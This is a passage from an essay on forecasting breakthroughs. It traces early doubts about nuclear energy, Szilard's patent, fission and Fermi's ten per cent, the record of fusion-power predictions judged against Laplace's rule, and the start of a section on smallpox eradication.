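The record of failure was also short. Counting from Soddy's remark in 1903, there had been 30 years without success by 1933, and Laplace's rule gives a 10/41, or 24%, chance of success within the next ten years. Counting from 1919, when Rutherford published the first artificial break-up of a nucleus, the chance is 10/25, or 40%. The rule tends to overestimate when the record is short, so a physicist in 1933 could reasonably have put the chance at 5% or 10%, but not have said it could never happen.

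Two physicists came close to stating what was missing. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Landau's reply comes from Rudolf Peierls's later recollection, but a similar remark that Rutherford made in January 1936 is in print. Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons were unusually good at changing nuclei, and Rutherford said they opened up new possibilities "if only a method could be found" of making them in quantity with little energy, which is what a chain reaction does.

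The historian John Jenkin, whose argument *Advent calendar #23* summarises, thinks that Rutherford was deliberately gloomy in public because he saw that neutrons might lead to a terrible weapon and wanted to put people off. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he feared the energy might come before people had learned to live in peace. But someone trying to hide the danger would hardly have drawn a public audience's attention to slow neutrons. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" speech is little evidence of how well sceptics forecast, because Rutherford wasn't giving his honest opinion.

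### Szilard's idea and Szilard's patent

Rutherford's speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London that year. He brought Rutherford a two-stage scheme in which alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office." Rutherford was right to reject the scheme, because each stage would have wasted nearly all its particles.

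Szilard had a better idea while walking in London. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He began filing British patents in the spring of 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard's patent is much weaker than his idea of a chain reaction. In its first example, carbon absorbs a double neutron (two neutrons stuck together) and emits a single one. Beryllium absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one, which returns to the carbon. Nobody had ever observed a double neutron, and this chain could at best sustain itself without growing. In another example, beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two. That chain would grow, except that each step uses up about 1.7 MeV instead of releasing energy. Szilard also described the heat exchanger and turbine of a power plant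 whose fuel he couldn't identify. A physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have put it aside.

Parts of the patent looked less strange then than they do now. Rutherford himself had suggested double neutrons in 1920, and the atomic masses published at the time suggested that the beryllium reaction would release energy. The patent also says that a lump thicker than some critical value could explode, which is true of a bomb. An early draft named uranium and thorium as promising because they are heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. That reasoning was sound about energy but gave no grounds to expect extra neutrons. Because we now know that uranium works, it's easy to notice that mention of it and forget the beryllium.

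Most of the physicists who ignored Szilard had never seen his secret patent. He wanted someone to test the elements one by one for extra neutrons, but found no enthusiasm in Britain. Physicists had reason to doubt that any particular element would work, but it was harder to justify not looking, since the experiments were fairly cheap and nobody had a physical argument that all of them would fail.

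By the end of 1938 even Szilard had lost hope. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, after ruling out indium, which had once seemed promising.

### Fission

That same month, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. A nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. The extra neutron makes it wobble and stretch into a dumb-bell, and the two positively charged ends push each other apart. They calculated that each split, which Frisch named fission, releases about 200 MeV.

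Fermi's group had begun bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought they were making elements heavier than uranium. They were actually splitting it, as were the chemists in Berlin and Paris who spent the next four years trying to identify the products. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Until then, nuclei had only been known to lose small fragments. When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Szilard heard the news in America and on 26 January 1939 cabled London to disregard his letter.

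By Rutherford's arithmetic, fission would still have consumed far more energy than it released, even at 200 MeV per fission, if it had required million-volt protons. With one proton in 100 million hitting a nucleus, the energy put in would have been 500,000 times the energy released. But a neutron doesn't lose energy to electrons as a proton does, so it travels through the material until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes, and slow neutrons split uranium better than fast ones. If each fission also released neutrons, the experimenter would only have to supply the first few.

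In January 1939 nobody had yet shown that fission released neutrons. In February *Science News Letter*, an American weekly, reported that producing the neutrons to cause fission still took more energy than fission released. This repeated Rutherford's calculation, which would have been correct if every neutron had to come from a laboratory source.

### How a chain reaction grows

Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. If k is 2, one fission leads to 2, then 4, then 8. After 10 steps the latest generation has about 1,000 fissions, after 20 about a million, and after 80 about 1.2 × 10²⁴ (2⁸⁰), roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated in June 1939 that in a large enough mass, all the available uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

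The outcome depends on whether k is above or below 1. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.99, the number shrinks by 1% in each generation, and after 1,000 generations there will almost certainly be none left. If k is 1.01, there will be about 21 million. A physicist who raised the k of a uranium pile from 0.5 to 0.99 would therefore have made enormous progress without producing any useful power, just as Wilbur Wright could have greatly improved an underpowered aeroplane without getting it to fly.

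Fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. For k to reach 1, at least 40% of them must split another nucleus before they escape or something else absorbs them. This is difficult in ordinary uranium because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that slow neutrons split. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Fermi solved the problem by spacing the uranium among bricks of very pure graphite, which slows neutrons and absorbs few of them.

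### "It should have happened long ago"

Rutherford had another argument, which would also have applied to neutrons. In January 1922 he told a worried friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that he slept quite soundly, because if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch reasoned the same way in early 1939. When a colleague in Copenhagen, Christian Møller, suggested that fission might cause a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that fission couldn't release enough neutrons to sustain one, because uranium deposits still existed.

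The strength of this argument depends on what it is meant to rule out. In 1903 Rutherford joked that a wave of disintegration might spread through all matter and turn the globe into helium. Lightning, volcanoes and cosmic rays have had billions of years to start such a wave, so the Earth's survival is excellent evidence against one. But it is very little evidence against a reaction that needs materials or arrangements not found in nature. Gunpowder, for example, has never been found in nature, although its ingredients (charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre) all occur there.

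Anything that reacted easily would have done so long ago, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a later debate about Fermi. We can therefore expect some of the materials left today to be just short of reacting, and engineers look for those.

A chain reaction had already happened in nature. In 1972 French scientists noticed that some uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained 0.717% uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720%, and other samples from the mine contained much less. The missing uranium-235 had undergone fission about two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so at that time it made up more than 3% of natural uranium, about as much as in the fuel of many modern power stations. Groundwater seeped into the ore and slowed the neutrons, as Fermi's graphite did. The natural reactor ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years without exploding.

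Rutherford and Frisch assumed in their argument that a natural chain reaction would have been obvious. The one at Oklo left a trace so faint that scientists found it only by measuring uranium to a few parts in a thousand. Rutherford and Frisch could have questioned their assumption at the time, even though they could not have known about Oklo.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi moved to New York in January 1939 and heard about fission within weeks. Around 1 February, Szilard asked him to consider keeping research on chain reactions secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction might follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that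 ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, argues that Fermi's estimate was too low. Known physics gave no reason to think a chain reaction unlikely, so the natural default was that it was possible. Physicists would have learned a new fact if it had turned out to be impossible. The lack of a demonstration by February 1939 was weak evidence against it, because nobody would have demonstrated one by then even if it was possible. Yudkowsky also suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the solemn senior scientist, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. Nothing in the conversation confirms this guess about Fermi's motives.

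Commenters on the essay raised several objections, the most direct being that nobody had yet detected neutrons from fission, so a chain reaction also depended on an unknown fact. Uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while stable nuclei of medium weight have only 1.3 to 1.5, so the pieces of a split nucleus start out with too many neutrons to be stable. They can emit some, which helps a chain reaction. They can also turn neutrons into protons by beta decay, in which the nucleus emits an electron, but this doesn't help. Physicists already knew that the products of bombarded uranium underwent beta decay, but not how many neutrons came out first.

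In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, published that May, Yudkowsky conceded in response to a second objection that Fermi's figure might have been justifiable, because every route to a bomb may have depended on uranium-235. No other isotope that can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons survives in useful amounts in nature. Uranium-235 survives only because its half-life is about 700 million years. The next longest-lived isotope that could plausibly make a bomb has a half-life of about two million years. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb and is made from uranium-238, but producing it in quantity takes a reactor, and the first reactors ran on uranium-235. With slightly different nuclear physics, there might have been no bomb for many decades.

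This shows that the existence of uranium-235 was a matter of luck, but it is a poor defence of what Fermi said in February 1939. Bohr only proposed that month that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, so Fermi can hardly have based his estimate on its rarity. Frisch's experiments also showed that slow neutrons split something in natural uranium, so a suitable isotope was already there, however improbable that might have seemed in 1937.

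One commenter also argued that having many elements to choose from adds little to the chance that at least one would work, because fission probably releases neutrons in all of them or in none.

Other physicists thought neutrons were more likely. On 26 January John Dunning, also at Columbia, wrote in his notebook that secondary neutrons, if emitted, could make a "self perpetuating" reaction possible, and called them highly important. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. He changed his mind when he saw the signals on an oscilloscope, and within minutes suggested that neutrons should accompany fission. Neither man gave a probability, but both saw a physical reason to look for neutrons at once.

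It is also unclear what Fermi's ten per cent referred to. It looks too low as an estimate of whether fission released any neutrons, given how many excess neutrons the fragments had. It was quite sensible as an estimate of whether a bomb could be built within a few years. Someone might have put the chance of extra neutrons at 70%, the chance that enough of them would cause further fissions at 50%, and the chance that anyone could then build a bomb within ten years at 30%. The product of these is about 10%.

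Yudkowsky warns against such calculations because people list everything that must go right and forget that there may be several ways to succeed, as there were with the bomb. In February 1939 nobody had thought of plutonium. Louis Turner of Princeton in effect proposed it the following year, and it was used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The two routes were not independent, since both needed uranium-235, but a second way of getting bomb material still improved the odds.

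### What to do about ten per cent

Rabi didn't dispute Fermi's estimate of 10%, but he pointed out that a patient with a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia takes it seriously. The same would have been true at 5%. Fermi conflated how likely a chain reaction was with what to do about it when he called the possibility "remote".

The first step, measuring the neutrons, took only a few weeks, some uranium and a little radium, part of which Szilard rented with money from friends. Even a 1% chance that such a weapon was possible would have justified spending a few thousand dollars to find out, since Germany was as able as anyone to discover it. Fermi made the measurement, so on that question he acted as though the possibility deserved attention.

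Fermi and Szilard's real disagreement was about secrecy, which was a much greater burden. Physicists relied on open publication, and a ban would work only if every laboratory joined in. Fermi agreed to delay his papers in March, once there was evidence that fission released neutrons. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs, and the ban collapsed. The second Paris paper, of 22 April, reported 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within a week it had prompted physicists in Germany to write to the education ministry about a reactor and to the War Office about an explosive. By summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research.

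Szilard correctly predicted the effect of publication, although secrecy might only have delayed it. Fermi spent that summer studying cosmic rays in Michigan.

### After the neutrons

Measurements in March and April gave an average of 2 neutrons per fission in New York and 3.5 in Paris. For a chain reaction, half of those neutrons would have to cause another fission if the New York figure was right, or a little under a third if the Paris figure was. Reaching that fraction was an engineering problem with a definite target, and physicists could no longer reasonably call a chain reaction a remote possibility.

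Physicists were more doubtful about a bomb. Bohr argued in April that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, whose atoms are chemically identical to those of uranium-238 and only about 1% lighter. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said. In June Peierls, by then at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He published it after becoming convinced that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to work and that separating uranium-235 was improbable. Even Szilard wrote in March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it.

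These doubts were reasonable in 1939 because they rested on specific obstacles that nobody yet knew how to overcome, but they didn't have to prevent action. The British physicist George Thomson thought a power source had an even chance and an explosive was far less likely, but he still considered the possibility worth investigating. On 26 April, four days after the Paris paper, a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. Britain's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, did not believe in the bomb, and by the autumn the work was close to being dropped.

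In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls revived the idea of building a bomb when they calculated that it needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons estimated earlier. A determined government could produce that much. Bohr had assumed that no country would make the enormous industrial effort required. He was nearly right about the size of the effort, but the United States made it, spending two billion dollars and building whole industries to separate uranium-235 and make plutonium.

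### From 2 to 4,500

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020, AI Impacts) compares the first nuclear weapons with the earlier trend in explosives. It rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. That figure had risen from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and it reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

Explosives would have taken about three million years to reach 4,500 if they had kept improving by the same amount each year, or about 5,600 years if they had kept improving by the same percentage each year, quadrupling every thousand years. By either estimate, the jump easily counts as a large discontinuity.

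Grace lists four features that may help to explain the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered phenomenon, and governments spent far more on it than on earlier explosives. It was already worth a huge effort by the time anyone understood that it was possible. And a chain reaction has a threshold, so there was no series of weak nuclear explosives to improve. The threshold explains why there were no intermediate points between 2 and the thousands, and the new phenomenon explains why the jump was so large. Chemical explosives rearrange electrons, which releases only a few electron volts per molecule, and improving them would never have led to fission.

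A forecaster who only extended the trend in explosives would therefore have missed the bomb. But physicists had known for decades roughly how much energy atoms held. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons told the British Association that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as an equal weight of TNT. The 1945 bombs fell far short of that figure, mainly because most of their weight was casing, conventional explosive and nuclear material that never split.

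## Fusion power since the 1950s

Fusion joins light nuclei, as the Sun does with hydrogen, while fission splits heavy ones. By 1955 physicists had used both in bombs, but only fission in a reactor. That August the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades". Seventy-one years later there is still no fusion power plant.

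### The comparison with fission

Bhabha explained in his speech why he was hopeful (reprinted by the UN's nuclear agency, IAEA, 2008). The hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion releases energy, and no known science ruled out a controlled version. He also reminded the audience that Fermi's first reactor was less than fifteen years old.

That last point is an outside view with a very small reference class. Fermi achieved a chain reaction four years after the discovery of fission, and a Soviet reactor was supplying a power grid by 1954. The hydrogen bomb went from a workable design to a full test in under two years. By comparison, twenty years for fusion looked cautious. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, another nuclear spokesman of the period called twenty years the normal time for bringing a new technology into use. Some American electricity companies feared that fusion would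 make their planned fission plants obsolete before the plants were finished.

A second IAEA history suggests that Bhabha was right "in some sense", because within twenty years physicists could hold a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and electrons, at more than ten million degrees. This is too generous, because Bhabha clearly meant a usable source of power. He said that when his prediction came true, the world's energy problem would be solved forever.

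Other physicists grew more careful after a mistaken claim of fusion. Early in 1958 John Cockcroft, who had split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion. One headline read "A sun of our own". ZETA's neutrons turned out to come from another process. That September, Cockcroft agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that it might take ten years to get as much energy out of a plasma as went in. They thought it would take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practical. The American physicist Edward Teller expected it to take longer still. He compared fusion with flight a century earlier, when people did not yet understand how air moves, and said that researchers had not yet begun to ask the significant questions.

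### Density, temperature and time

The fission precedent misled people because the two reactions need different conditions. Neutrons can enter uranium nuclei at room temperature, but fusion has to bring together nuclei that repel each other. Firing a beam of nuclei at a cold target fails because, as Rutherford explained in 1933, nearly all the energy goes into electrons. If all the fuel is at about 100 million degrees, however, the energy a nucleus loses in a collision stays in the plasma and is wasted only when it leaks out, so the problem is to stop it leaking.

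The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. About a fifth of the energy from each reaction goes to a helium nucleus, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. A neutron carries off the rest. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, and τ the confinement time, which measures how slowly the plasma loses heat. In the useful range of temperatures, heating by helium grows roughly as n²T². The plasma's stored heat is proportional to nT, so it leaks out at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Setting the heating above the leak and cancelling gives the condition

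n × T × τ > a constant.

The left-hand side is the triple product. With T in thousands of electron volts, the constant is about 3 × 10²¹. At 170 million degrees (15,000 electron volts), a plasma of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a few millionths of the density of air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

A hydrogen bomb meets the condition by using a fission bomb to compress the fuel so much that it burns before it can fly apart. Although the bomb was excellent evidence that fusion releases energy, it provided almost none that anyone could hold a plasma for two seconds.

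*Fusion* (Post, 1971), by a physicist who worked on the problem at Livermore in California, explains what went wrong. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a strong field should keep them off the walls. But in the first magnetic bottles the whole plasma slid towards the weaker field, like a ball rolling off a hill, and hit the wall within microseconds. Physicists fixed this by about 1961 by reshaping the fields. Turbulence then made the plasma escape in milliseconds, still far too fast for a steady reactor.

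For years, plasma losses in ring-shaped machines seemed to follow a rule that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s. In the standard theory, doubling the magnetic field cuts the losses to a quarter, and hotter plasmas leak less. Under Bohm's rule, doubling the field only halves the losses, and hotter plasmas leak more. Around 1966, losses in the world's largest ring-shaped machine, at Princeton, still fitted Bohm's rule. Then a Soviet machine called T-3 held a plasma at about 10 million degrees for some 10 milliseconds, far longer than the rule predicted. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field, and most large fusion machines since have used the same design.

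Progress after that was fast. According to the IAEA booklet, the triple product has doubled every 1.8 years since the tokamak's invention. Dean (2002) reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100-million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 million watts by the mid-1990s. But fusion power has a threshold, as a chain reaction does, and these gains all came below it, even though extrapolating them would have made anyone very optimistic.

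Physicists also had to build machines around behaviour they couldn't predict. In 1982 they found that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once it receives enough heating power. A model that reliably calculates how much power this takes appeared only in 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*.

### From a hot plasma to cheap electricity

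Most of the work of building a fusion power plant lies outside plasma physics. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration listed 21 requirements for a demonstration plant, and only four concerned plasma physics. The others included magnets, materials, maintenance, tritium handling, and economics. The order of difficulty was different in fission, because a working reactor already produced heat that engineers could use to boil water.

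The neutrons cause many of the engineering problems. They carry most of the energy, so a plant has to catch them in a thick blanket around the plasma, where they also weaken the structure and make it radioactive. Tritium is too scarce to buy in bulk, so the blanket must contain lithium, which the neutrons turn into tritium. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) still lists structural materials, the inner wall, the blanket and tritium processing among the main unsolved problems.

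"Net energy" can therefore mean several things. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory at Livermore, fired 2.05 million joules at a target holding a tiny fuel capsule, and fusion released 3.15 million. No one had previously got more energy from fusion than they had put into the target. But the lasers drew about 300 million joules from the grid, and the burst lasted less than a billionth of a second. If a future plant had lasers that were 10% efficient and turbines that turned 40% of the heat into electricity, each shot would have to release 25 times the laser energy just to power the lasers, compared with about 1.5 times in 2022. The plant might have to do this ten times a second, with a new target each time. A company can therefore truthfully say that one machine has achieved net fusion energy even though, as nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion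 programme* (2026) notes, nobody has built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes.

### Always thirty years away

Later forecasters knew about plasma instabilities and still expected fusion too soon. In February 1968 David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between about 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* revisited this forecast and reported that ITER, a giant international tokamak in France, was due to start in 2025, a date it has since missed. Optimistic estimates in the article had the first power plants following no sooner than 2040.

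In a 1971 article, Post predicted that the first applications of fusion would come in the 1980s. He called his predictions "those of an optimist" and acknowledged that no decisive experiment had yet shown fusion to be feasible.

By the 1980s the receding date had become a joke. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the familiar wording to a 1990 issue of *Business Week*, in which the physicist Robert Park added that it now seemed to be 60 years. To test the joke, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022 and recorded each one's estimate of how far away fusion was. They concluded that the expected wait for first power was 19.3 years in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022, and that this disproves the joke, "technically speaking".

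These four numbers are less reliable than they look. They match points on a curve fitted to all the texts about first power, not averages of what scientists said at the time. Only one of those texts dates from before 2000, a 1989 report that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the 19.3 depends heavily on a single vague remark. Another text, from 2020, is about when ITER will sustain a reaction, although ITER will never generate electricity.

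At least a dozen of the 45 entries only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. One is a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, yet Takeda and colleagues count it as a forecast of 50 years. They argue that writers who quote such a number probably share the sentiment, which is plainly false in this case. Nearly all the jokes are in the figures for commercial power, so they distort the figures for first power less.

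Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the expected waits, which fell by 2.5 years per decade for first power and 4.3 for commercial power, according to their table. One sentence of their text swaps the two slopes, and the next gives them correctly. Neither trend is statistically significant. If expectations had not changed, slopes this steep would appear by chance about one time in five for first power and one in six for commercial power.

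Even if the trends are real, they do little to show that the forecasts were accurate. When a forecast is on course, the remaining wait shrinks by ten years every decade, so if it shrinks by only 2.5, the expected date has slipped by 7.5 years. The estimate in one popular book in the table, that a fusion plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years, was the same in 2005 and in the 2012 edition.

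Adding each wait on the fitted curve to its year gives expected dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, so the expected date stopped getting later in the curve's last ten years, from 2012 to 2022. That may reflect real progress, but several of the latest texts report the hopes of companies that were raising money.

### What the waiting-time rule gives

The United States began funding magnetic fusion research in 1951, and about 75 years have passed without a fusion power plant. The waiting-time form of Laplace's rule, m/(n + m + 1), gives a 20/96, or about 21%, chance of one within the next 20 years. The chance reaches 50% after another 76 years.

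In the letter *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), a plasma physicist with 60 years' experience, recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the programme was 10 years old, and 30 years away when it was 30. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same waits for a 50% chance of success. Turchi's pattern only roughly matches the historical forecasts. It fits the American plan of 1976, which aimed at a date 22 years off when the programme was 25 years old. It doesn't fit Bhabha's forecast of 20 years, made when the programme was about four years old, or the texts of 2022, most of which gave about 20 years when it was 71. Experts have usually predicted a wait of 20 or 30 years, whatever the programme's age.

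The rule would not have corrected Bhabha's 1955 forecast. With n = 4, it gives an 80% chance of success within 20 years. In 1971 it would have given Post's first applications a 48% chance of arriving by 1990. Its estimates became more cautious than the experts' only as the failures accumulated. In 1955 the better guide was the fact that nobody had ever confined a hot plasma.

Turchi also offers electric rocket propulsion as a counterexample. Engineers used to tell the same joke about it, with the same 30 years, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He suggests that rocket engineers succeeded because they could build and test one small thruster after another. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in two months, whereas a large tokamak takes a decade or more to build.

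### Was the money missing?

Many fusion researchers instead attribute the failed forecasts to a lack of funding. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the field "was funded at a sub-critical level" for much of its history. If the forecasts depended on money that never came, we can learn little about fusion from their failure.

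The best evidence for this is the 1976 plan itself, ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It sets out five funding levels and leaves the choice to the government:

| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | perhaps never | no total given |
| II. Moderately expanding | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
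| III. Aggressive | late 1990s (1998) | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but the government never carried it out. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) shows that funding fell far below the plan and that none of the big machines meant to follow the first one was built. Dean chaired the committee that wrote the plan, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the budget figures support him. The yearly amounts for magnetic fusion in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to 1978 dollars, total about $4.6 billion from 1978 to 1998, or 30% of what level III of the plan required. The plan called for nearly $900 million in 1988, but the programme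 received about $200 million. The programme was moving towards level I, at which the planners had warned that a practical system might never be built.

The same thing happened in the 1990s. In 1995, a review panel said that building a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was a reasonable goal if the money was available, according to the physics news service AIP. The next year, Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third.

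Because the plan was never tested, its 1998 date counts as neither a failed forecast, as Bhabha's was, nor a successful one. Even at level III, the planners gave dates for a tokamak ranging from 1995 if the physics went well to 2005 if it went badly, and they allowed for results so poor that they would have to reassess the whole approach.

Other forecasts proved too optimistic even though the work was funded. Post's timetable required that budgets not stagnate or shrink and that spending on engineering grow. After inflation, American spending on magnetic fusion rose more than sixfold between 1971 and 1978 and stayed near that level until 1984, yet no application arrived in the 1980s. NIF received several billion dollars from the nuclear weapons programme. In 2004 its builders were aiming for ignition around 2010, but they didn't achieve it until 2022. Europe's share of ITER's cost has reached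 €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), and ITER is many years late. Money was probably necessary, but these cases suggest that forecasters would have been too optimistic even with it.

The purpose of the forecast also matters. A minister deciding whether to pay for a programme needs to know what would happen with full funding, and the record from years of low budgets is weak evidence of that. Someone who only wants to know when fusion will arrive should count budget cuts among the usual causes of delay, along with strikes and late deliveries, because energy research has often lost its funding when oil became cheap.

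### Fusion at the end of 2026

NIF has repeated its 2022 result several times and is still the only machine to have released more fusion energy than it put into the fuel target. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company near Boston, hopes to be next with a tokamak called SPARC. In August the company said it would start operating SPARC "in coming months", beginning with low-power tests. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) sets out the company's case. SPARC's design target is ten times as much fusion power as heating power, so it could fall well short of that and still pass break-even.

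Investors put nearly $9 billion into private fusion companies between 2021 and 2025. Commonwealth has raised about $4 billion, including another $1 billion in July 2026 (Dina 2026, *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*). Most other companies are much further from break-even. In August, Fuse said it had produced 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot, the highest yield of any fusion company (Proctor 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). That yield corresponds to at most four joules of fusion energy, and NIF's 2022 shot released nearly a million times as much.

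ITER's assembly is going better than it used to. Engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine sections almost six months early and lowered the seventh into place in late November. *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (Voltgrid News, 2026) expects the last two by the middle of 2027. Even so, under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. In 2020, those experiments were planned for 2035.

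Official forecasts for fusion electricity now cluster around 2040. Britain plans to finish a prototype plant by then, and in 2021 the US National Academies thought a pilot plant could run between 2035 and 2040 with urgent investment. On 2 December the European Commission promised rules and financing for commercial plants by 2034, but set no date for electricity. Most companies in a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service were more optimistic, expecting a commercially viable plant by 2035. Laplace's rule gives about an 11% chance of any fusion power plant by then.

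### Do new magnets or money change the odds?

The rule's 21% would be too low if somebody had removed the binding constraint, the obstacle that caused the earlier attempts to fail.

Commonwealth's magnets remove one obstacle because they use a newer kind of superconductor that still works in very strong magnetic fields. If the plasma's pressure stays at the same fraction of the magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so SPARC could produce about 28 times as much power from the same volume. A machine with a stronger field can therefore be much smaller, cheaper and quicker to build, qualities that Turchi thought fusion lacked. According to Shankland, outside experts' main doubt about SPARC was whether its magnets would work. Commonwealth tested a large prototype in 2021 and has since tested 13 of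 the production magnets.

Fusion's long record of failure is a poor guide to whether the SPARC tokamak will break even. In 1997 the European tokamak JET, with much weaker magnets than SPARC's, released about two-thirds as much fusion power as its heating systems put in. SPARC has to raise that ratio by half to break even.

For forecasts of fusion electricity, the base rate from earlier fusion projects still deserves most of its weight. Better magnets don't help breed tritium or toughen steel, and a smaller machine with the same output sends more neutrons through each square metre of wall. In 2015, researchers at MIT said that such magnets might make a practical fusion reactor possible "in as little as a decade", but that date has passed without one.

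The American government spent roughly $25 billion, at 2024 prices, on magnetic fusion between 1953 and 2000. Private companies raised $2.2 billion in 2025, and at that rate they would raise the same amount in about eleven years. If the next twenty years bring as much work on fusion as all previous years combined, measuring by effort instead of calendar time raises the estimated chance of a power plant in that period from 21% to 50%.

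That is probably too high, because dozens of companies are dividing the money among rival designs, and all the designs that use deuterium and tritium need the same untested blankets to breed tritium. The money also may not last. Dina attributes much of the enthusiasm to the electricity demand of AI data centres, and investors could lose interest as governments did when the energy crisis ended. About a one-in-three chance of a plant of any kind by 2046 seems reasonable, and a lower chance of one that can compete on price. Success at SPARC should raise the estimate only modestly, since SPARC has no breeding blanket or turbine.

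## Smallpox eradication and the campaigns that failed

In 1966, a sceptic about smallpox eradication could count failed campaigns against other diseases, whereas a sceptic about fusion power has to count the years of one long attempt. Eradicating a disease means ending its spread everywhere, so that people can stop vaccinating or spraying against it. Health workers had tried to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, but all four diseases still existed when the World Health Organization (WHO) voted in May 1966 to pay for a ten-year campaign against smallpox. The last natural case of smallpox occurred eleven years later.

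### The record in 1966

The dates below come from *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history that the WHO published in 1988.

| Disease | Start | Method | Position in May 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1909 | Drugs and latrines | Goal dropped decades earlier |
| Yellow fever | 1918 | Mosquito control in cities | Goal dropped in the 1930s |
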